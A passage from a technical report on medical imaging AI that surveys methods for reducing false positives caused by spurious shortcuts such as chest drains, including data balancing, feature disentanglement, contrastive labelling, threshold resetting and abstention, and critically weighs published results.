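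false positives = 20 × 30% + 810 × 5% = 46.5, a specificity of 94%

The true difference of 25 percentage points has shrunk to 11. A smaller effect might disappear, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the drains do not matter. Checking a few hundred normal films by hand would be a better use of time than labelling thousands automatically.

Even with perfect labels, the split does not prove that the drain causes the false alarms. Patients with a drain are often sicker and may still have a little air around the lung. The hospital could erase the drains from the 30 false positives and, as a control, make edits of the same shape elsewhere on the same films. If the software called most of the films negative after the drain was erased but not after the control edit, the drain would be the likely cause. If it still called them positive without the drain, either the erasure had failed or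 the software was responding to something else these patients have in common.

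## Ways to reduce false positives and spurious explanations

Once a hospital has erased drains from its images and shown that they cause false alarms, the developer can try to stop the model from using them by changing the training images, the training procedure or the explanations. A hospital that cannot retrain the model can still change how it uses the model's scores. Most studies of retraining report only accuracy or AUC, so readers often have to work out the effect on healthy patients from other figures.

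### Changing the training data

In the invented hospital with 1,000 training films, a drain multiplied the odds of a collapsed lung by 18. A developer can cancel this link by giving some films more weight than others during training:

| | Films | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 45 | 10 | 450 |
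| No collapsed lung, no drain | 855 | 0.53 | 450 |

A drain now appears in half of each class, so it no longer changes the odds of disease. The faint line previously gave a probability of 98% with a drain and 19% without one. It now gives 69% in both cases, so the model detects the disease in the untreated patient at a threshold of 0.5. For the skin fold that caused a false positive in a patient with a drain, the probability drops from 80% to 18%.

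Balancing can lower sensitivity for treated patients. Suppose a patient with a drain has only one visible sign of collapse, and that sign is five times as common with a collapsed lung as without one. Before balancing, the model also uses the drain and puts the probability of collapse at 91%. After balancing, it puts the probability at 36% and misses the patient. Balancing also makes ten films supply half of what the network learns about collapsed lungs, and the network may simply memorise them. The developer also has to know about the drain and needs labels for it on normal films too, where such labels are rare.

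Balancing does not help with rib ends or pleural plaques, which the Sheffield software marked because they look like nodules. If Maiter and colleagues are right that its normal training films were too uniform, the remedy is to train on more varied normal films and label the harmless findings in them. Labelling a finding "pleural plaque" identifies the patch to discount, while labelling the film "no cancer" only pushes its score down during training. However, the network may also learn to discount cancers that resemble the harmless finding, as some calcifications in the breast do. Maiter and colleagues did not test this remedy, so its effect on specificity and sensitivity in Sheffield is unknown.

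Developers can also alter their training images or add synthetic ones. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering training images made it harder for networks to detect race and improved fairness between groups. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports a similar benefit from synthetic X-rays. However, fairness between groups can improve without reducing the total number of false positives.

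### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Instead of changing the data, a developer can make the network store information about the disease and the shortcut separately, which researchers call feature disentanglement. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Their network reduces each image to four numbers. Two of them (z₁) predict the disease, and the other two (z₂) predict the shortcut, such as the patient's sex. Training minimises

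loss = ½ × (disease loss + shortcut loss) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other, and λ sets the weight given to that dependence. Training the network to predict sex concentrates the information about sex in z₂, and the last term then penalises any overlap with z₁.

The benchmark tried three versions of D:

- Distance correlation checks whether patients who are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. It is zero only if the two are independent.
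- Mutual information measures how much z₂ reveals about z₁, and is also zero only if they are independent. An additional network has to estimate it.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂ differ.

A fourth method, adversarial training, does not split the numbers. A second classifier tries to predict sex from all of them, and the main network minimises

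loss = disease loss − λ × sex loss

so it gains when the second classifier fails.

Müller and Berens used three datasets. In Stanford chest X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the disease was drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. The third dataset contained handwritten digits in thick or thin strokes. In training, 95% of the images followed the planted link, so nearly all the patients with fluid were men and nearly all those without it were women. The tests used images with no link and images with the link reversed.

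The table gives the AUCs. Its last column shows how often a simple program correctly identified the patient's sex from the numbers meant to represent the disease, compared with 50% by chance.

| Method | Chest, no link | Chest, reversed | Retina, reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
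| Adversarial + balancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation + balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information + balancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Mean discrepancy + balancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining balancing with distance correlation works better than balancing alone. Their results on retinal scans support this, although the results of balancing alone varied widely between training runs. On chest X-rays the advantage is 0.01, well within that variation. The combination did remove more information about sex, but a model can contain such information without relying on it, as the tests of OSCAR's X-ray models suggested.

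Mean discrepancy did poorly, perhaps because it is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, including when they are identical copies. The penalty therefore does not stop the network from storing the shortcut in both. On the retinal scans, the program could still detect the filter from the disease numbers 96% of the time after training with mean discrepancy and balancing.

Mutual information worked well without balancing but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with balancing.

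A 95% link is stronger than many links in real data. In the Munich data, about 85% of the films with a drain would show a collapsed lung if films with and without a collapse were equally common. At 85%, the methods did not substantially improve results on the digits, but several already helped on the chest X-rays.

The benchmark does not report specificity or sensitivity. This is a serious gap because violet ink beside moles nearly halved a classifier's specificity while its AUC barely changed. The methods also require the developer to have already identified and labelled the shortcut. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut if the first is removed.

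### Several shortcuts at once

Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, address that problem by separating the disease from several shortcuts together. Their network has one group of numbers for the disease and one for each shortcut. With L₀ as the disease loss and L₁ to L_N as the losses for N shortcuts, training minimises

loss = γ₀L₀ + γ₁L₁ + … + γ_N L_N + λ × (mutual information between the disease group and all the shortcut groups)

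The weights γ change during training to emphasize whichever task has the larger loss. Without them, the network may learn the disease poorly because sex and age are easier to learn.

In one experiment, the network was trained to detect fluid around the lungs on small chest X-rays, with sex and age as planted shortcuts. In another, it was trained to sort brain scans by the person's age, with sex and the study the scan came from as the shortcuts. Each shortcut matched the correct label in 90% of the training images. The table gives accuracy.

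| | Chest, same link | Chest, reversed | Chest, no link | Brain, same link | Brain, reversed | Brain, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6% | 42.6% | 64.0% | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Balancing | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| One shortcut removed | 87.2% | 51.0% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 45.7% | 58.9% |
| MIMM-X | 86.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

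Removing only one shortcut left the chest network's accuracy close to chance when the links were reversed, presumably because the network still used the other shortcut. MIMM-X and balancing both did much better. Fay and colleagues count a method as successful if accuracy does not drop when the links are reversed. By that test, MIMM-X nearly succeeded on the brain scans, but on the chest X-rays its accuracy fell by 16 points, compared with 7 for balancing. Balancing was also more accurate than MIMM-X on brain scans without a link.

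The stronger argument for MIMM-X is that it is more practical than balancing the data. Balancing the brain scans more than tripled the size of the training set, while MIMM-X used the original images. Balancing also becomes harder with each extra feature. Three yes-or-no features and one disease already make 16 combinations, and a hospital may have no patients in some of them.

MIMM-X still requires a list of the shortcuts in advance, as Fay and colleagues acknowledge. They report only accuracy, so a rise in sensitivity could mask a fall in specificity.

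### Labelling the shortcut from a few examples

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelling work. An expert names the suspected feature and picks ten images for each combination of disease and feature, or 40 in all for collapsed lungs and medical devices. A ready-made network, BiomedCLIP, turns every image into 512 numbers. The program averages these numbers separately for the expert's images with and without a device, then labels each remaining image according to which average it resembles more. These automatic labels had an AUC of 0.973 for devices on chest X-rays, but only 0.809 for rulers beside moles.

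SpurCon then trains a small additional network to give images with the same diagnosis similar numbers and images with different diagnoses dissimilar ones, an approach called contrastive learning. For an image i and another image p with the same diagnosis, the term to maximise is

log [ exp(s(i, p) / τ) / (sum over all other images a in the batch of exp(s(i, a) / τ)) ]

where s is the similarity of two images and τ a constant. SpurCon divides the pairs with the same diagnosis into three sets and averages the term within each. It gives a weight of 4 to pairs from the same patient in which only one film shows a device, 2 to pairs from the same patient with the same device status, and 1 to pairs from different patients. The heaviest weight thus falls on pairs that differ in little besides the device.

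Nadir and colleagues tested the method on films showing collapsed lungs and films labelled "No Finding". In the training set, about 98% of the films in each class had the same device status. In the test set, about half the films in each class showed a device.

| | Accuracy in the worst group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 35.6% | 0.690 |
| Same classifier with rare groups weighted up | 71.0% | 0.888 |
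| SpurCon | 73.0% | 0.889 |

The paper does not report specificity, but its worst-group accuracy of 73% sets a lower limit. Accuracy on normal films with a device is the specificity for that group, so that specificity was at least 73%. Likewise, sensitivity was at least 73% for collapsed lungs without a device. Most of the improvement came from giving more weight to the rare groups, which is a form of balancing, although it relied on SpurCon's automatic labels.

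Judging a method by its worst group can favor one that produces more false positives, as the skin cancer results show. The ordinary classifier was 98.2% accurate overall but had zero accuracy in its worst group. Since 98.2% of the test images were benign, it apparently called almost every mole benign. SpurCon raised worst-group accuracy to 65.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 80.3%. That implies a specificity of about 80%, so roughly one benign mole in five became a false positive, compared with fewer than one in fifty for the ordinary classifier. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.863 to 0.848, so SpurCon gained sensitivity by calling more moles malignant, not by better distinguishing malignant moles from benign ones.

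### Methods that do not require a named shortcut

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise heart failure on data where heart failure was misleadingly linked to old age. To limit the effect of that link, they first trained the network to recognise pneumonia on data without it, then retrained only the last layer on the heart failure data. On test patients without the link, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The method does not require the developer to know which feature misleads the model, but it does require a related task that is free of that feature.

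Freezing the network is not enough if it already detects the shortcut, as Kina and Petersen's experiment with chest drains and frozen foundation models showed.

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, trained a network to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, which should make it less likely to learn marks that the reports don't mention. They stamped the training X-rays with a different symbol for each of five conditions, and the symbols usually matched the diagnosis. After training, they adjusted each network on a small set of unstamped X-rays, then tested it on X-rays where the symbol for a condition appeared only if the patient did *not* have it.

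| Training on stamped films | AUC on unstamped films | AUC with misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis labels only | 0.814 | 0.012 |
| Images matched with reports | 0.804 | 0.648 |

This is close to a direct test for false positives, since every symbol was on a film without the disease. The ordinary network ranked almost all of these films above those with the disease. Matching with reports helped a great deal, but when the training films were clean, it gave a lower AUC on unstamped films than ordinary training did (0.812 against 0.867). Palepu and Beam did not measure specificity or sensitivity at a threshold.

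Reports often mention chest drains, so this training encourages a network to recognize them. That may be why all six CLIP-based models that Sourget and colleagues tested did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain.

### Training for better explanations

A developer can also penalise a model during training for relying on the wrong part of the image. A typical penalty uses the gradient of the score for each pixel:

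loss = disease loss + λ × (sum of the squared gradients over all pixels outside the relevant region)

Müller and Berens list such penalties among the known remedies but did not include them in their benchmark. Rueckel and colleagues used a related idea to reduce bias in detecting collapsed lungs. They trained on films with annotations drawn in the image.

The developer has to outline the relevant region but does not have to name the shortcut. A normal film has no lesion to outline, so the region has to be something like all of both lungs, and the penalty does not cover a drain inside it. The penalty can also increase false positives. In the example with the bright corner of the film, a model that ignored the corner had more than three times as many. A small gradient means only that slight changes to a hospital label do not affect the score. Adding the whole label might still affect it, so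 the developer would have to test that too.

Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, published in September 2026, tried to improve the location of the evidence by giving networks more information than a diagnosis. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: matching images with medical text, recognising altered copies of the same image by how they relate to other images (graph training), and drawing the outline of the lesion as a second task. The loss for the last of these is

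loss = diagnosis loss + λ × (two measures of the error in the outline)

They then checked whether the image patch most similar to the network's summary of the whole image lay inside a box around the lesion. Each cell below lists accuracy, then the share of images that passed this check.

| | Breast ultrasound | Skin lesions | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8%, 7% | 83.0%, 39% | 84.7%, 4% |
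| Text | 88.8%, 39% | 84.3%, 77% | 82.9%, 8% |
| Graph | 71.5%, 11% | 83.6%, 25% | 86.4%, 5% |
| Outlines | 89.7%, 13% | 86.2%, 27% | 85.6%, 12% |

Placing patches more accurately did not reliably reduce errors. On breast ultrasound, training with text increased the share of well-placed patches fivefold but did not change accuracy. On skin lesions, the most accurate network placed its patch worse than the network with ordinary training. Small differences in accuracy deserve little weight, because the paper gives more than one figure for ordinary training on collapsed lungs, including 78.9%. The check is also imperfect, because a patch can resemble the network's summary without having influenced the diagnosis.

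Even a perfect score on this check would not show whether false positives had fallen, because the check needs a lesion and so leaves out normal scans. Bai and colleagues also do not report specificity or sensitivity separately. A better test would compare specificity on the same normal scans before and after the change in training. Training with outlines seems the most promising method for normal scans, because the correct outline on a normal scan is empty and the network can learn to mark nothing. But Bai and colleagues use the outlines only in training, so a doctor would not see them.

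### Demographic shortcuts at other hospitals

A remedy that works on the developer's data may not work elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this for bias by age, race and sex. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five other methods. Some of these methods gave more weight to disadvantaged groups, and others used adversarial training to remove demographic information. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays.

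They judged the remedies mainly by missed disease, though they also reported differences in false alarms between groups. For the label "No Finding", they counted a sick patient whom the model called healthy as a false positive, which is a false negative in this report's terms.

With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that a model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several methods closed this gap at the Boston hospital while keeping a similar AUC. However, fairer models often gave less reliable probabilities for some groups, so a score of 30%, for example, could mean different risks in different groups.

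The improvement often did not carry over to the other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. A model trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at about the same rate. On the Boston films, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

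Removing demographic information worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap between patient groups at the hospital where it was trained. Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at other hospitals on average. Adversarial training also did better than the other methods.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that forcing a model to ignore demographics can harm its performance for everyone without guaranteeing equal treatment, and that a model isn't unfair merely because it encodes demographic information. Yang and colleagues partly agree, because demographics can affect disease risk, as sex does for breast cancer.

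A more recent experiment supports removing demographic information, at least within one dataset. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took the numerical features that pretrained networks extract from Stanford X-rays and erased whatever a linear model could use to predict age, race or sex. Before the erasure, a classifier built on BiomedCLIP wrongly called sick patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Afterwards the gap was 5.4 points, and the AUC had dropped by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, another network, the gap shrank only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP classifier's rate of missed disease went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

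Askari and Golnari do not report how the erasure affected results for healthy patients. A classifier that stops labelling sick young people as healthy may have become better at recognising disease in them, or it may now be labelling more young people as diseased whether or not they are sick. They tested the erasure only on the Stanford films, although the NIH films showed different gaps between groups. The erasure also requires labels for each demographic attribute.

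In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports that Haoran Zhang, one of Yang's co-authors, advises hospitals to test models developed elsewhere on their own patients, and to train models on their own data when they have enough.

### Resetting the threshold on local scans

A hospital that cannot retrain a model may still be able to adjust its threshold. To aim for a specificity of 95%, it needs local scans from patients whom later tests or follow-up confirmed as healthy. It runs the software on these scans and sets the threshold at the score that 95% of them do not exceed. The margin of error for the specificity is about three percentage points with 200 scans and about 1.4 with 1,000.

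This can make a model usable again after its scores have shifted, as those of Chapagai and colleagues' network did at Stanford. If the scores of healthy and sick patients follow bell curves of equal width, the network's AUC of about 0.83 implies that a threshold with 90% specificity would detect about 53% of the films with fluid in the lungs, instead of under 1%. The hospital would also need diseased scans to confirm that figure, because normal scans alone can't measure sensitivity.

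Researchers have set thresholds for mammography software by matching the specificity of radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold of 40 out of 100 for Lunit's software, which an earlier study had chosen to match the average radiologist in ordinary screening. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares the maker's threshold for another product with one that matched the human readers' specificity. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 4.5 reduced specificity to the readers' level and raised sensitivity from 88.7% to 92.1%, so the software detected cancer in 11 more of the 318 breasts that had it. Resetting the threshold locally can therefore increase false positives if the maker's threshold was stricter than the hospital wants.

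Software that does well on stored images may still need a new threshold when a hospital installs it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography software ran on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, without affecting care, its scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold. Differences between mammography machines may be one cause of such shifts. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, from August 2026, notes that most earlier studies had tested software at a single site with one vendor's device.

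Developers can reset the threshold without knowing about a spurious feature, but the model will still rely on that feature. If chest drains raise the scores of healthy patients, a higher threshold will prevent some of those false alarms, but it will also miss more untreated collapsed lungs, which score lower because the patients have no drain.

Reducing false positives can mean missing substantially more cancers, even when the model doesn't rely on a shortcut. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* examined 2,257 screening exams that radiologists had recalled for further tests. Cancelling the recalls that the software scored lowest would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, or roughly 600. It would also have lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, missing 17 more of the 305 cancers.

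### Leaving uncertain scans to radiologists

Software with two thresholds can abstain on uncertain scans, calling low scores negative and high scores positive and leaving everything in between to a radiologist. Excluding the uncertain scans when calculating specificity can overstate the benefit. Suppose that software with one threshold wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 normal scans, a specificity of 90%. With two thresholds, it calls 850 negative and 50 positive, and abstains on 100. Specificity is now 94.4% if the uncertain scans are left out, but the software has cleared only 85% of the normal scans. The final number of false positives depends on what radiologists do with the other 100.

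*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* estimates the effect of a simpler division of labour, using 122,969 Norwegian screening exams. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. It would have cleared the low-scoring exams by itself and left the rest to two radiologists. The last two rows follow from the reported rates.

| | Radiologists read all | Software clears scores 1–5 | Software clears scores 1–9 |
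|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Cancers found at screening | 0.61% | 0.60% | 0.53% |
| Women recalled without cancer | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| PPV of a recall | 19% | 23% | 44% |

Clearing scores 1 to 5 would have halved the number of readings and spared about 700 women a false-positive recall, but it would have missed about 12 cancers that the radiologists had found. Clearing scores 1 to 9 would have spared about 2,400 women but missed about 100 cancers. These estimates reuse the radiologists' original decisions, but radiologists might recall more of the remaining women if they knew the software had already removed the easiest exams.

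Abstention also works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and a shortcut can make it confident instead. In the example with the faint line, the drain raised the probability to 98%. A healthy patient with a drain and a similar line would get the same score, which is too high for the software to refer the film as uncertain.

Studies with radiologists provide little evidence so far that abstention reduces false positives. In the mammography study from the December 2026 radiology meeting, telling radiologists which predictions were uncertain raised sensitivity but did not significantly change specificity. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, from October 2026, reports an AUC of 0.830 for readers without the software, 0.840 with it, and 0.843 when they used it only in uncertain cases. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the study does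 not show whether limiting the software to uncertain cases made any difference.
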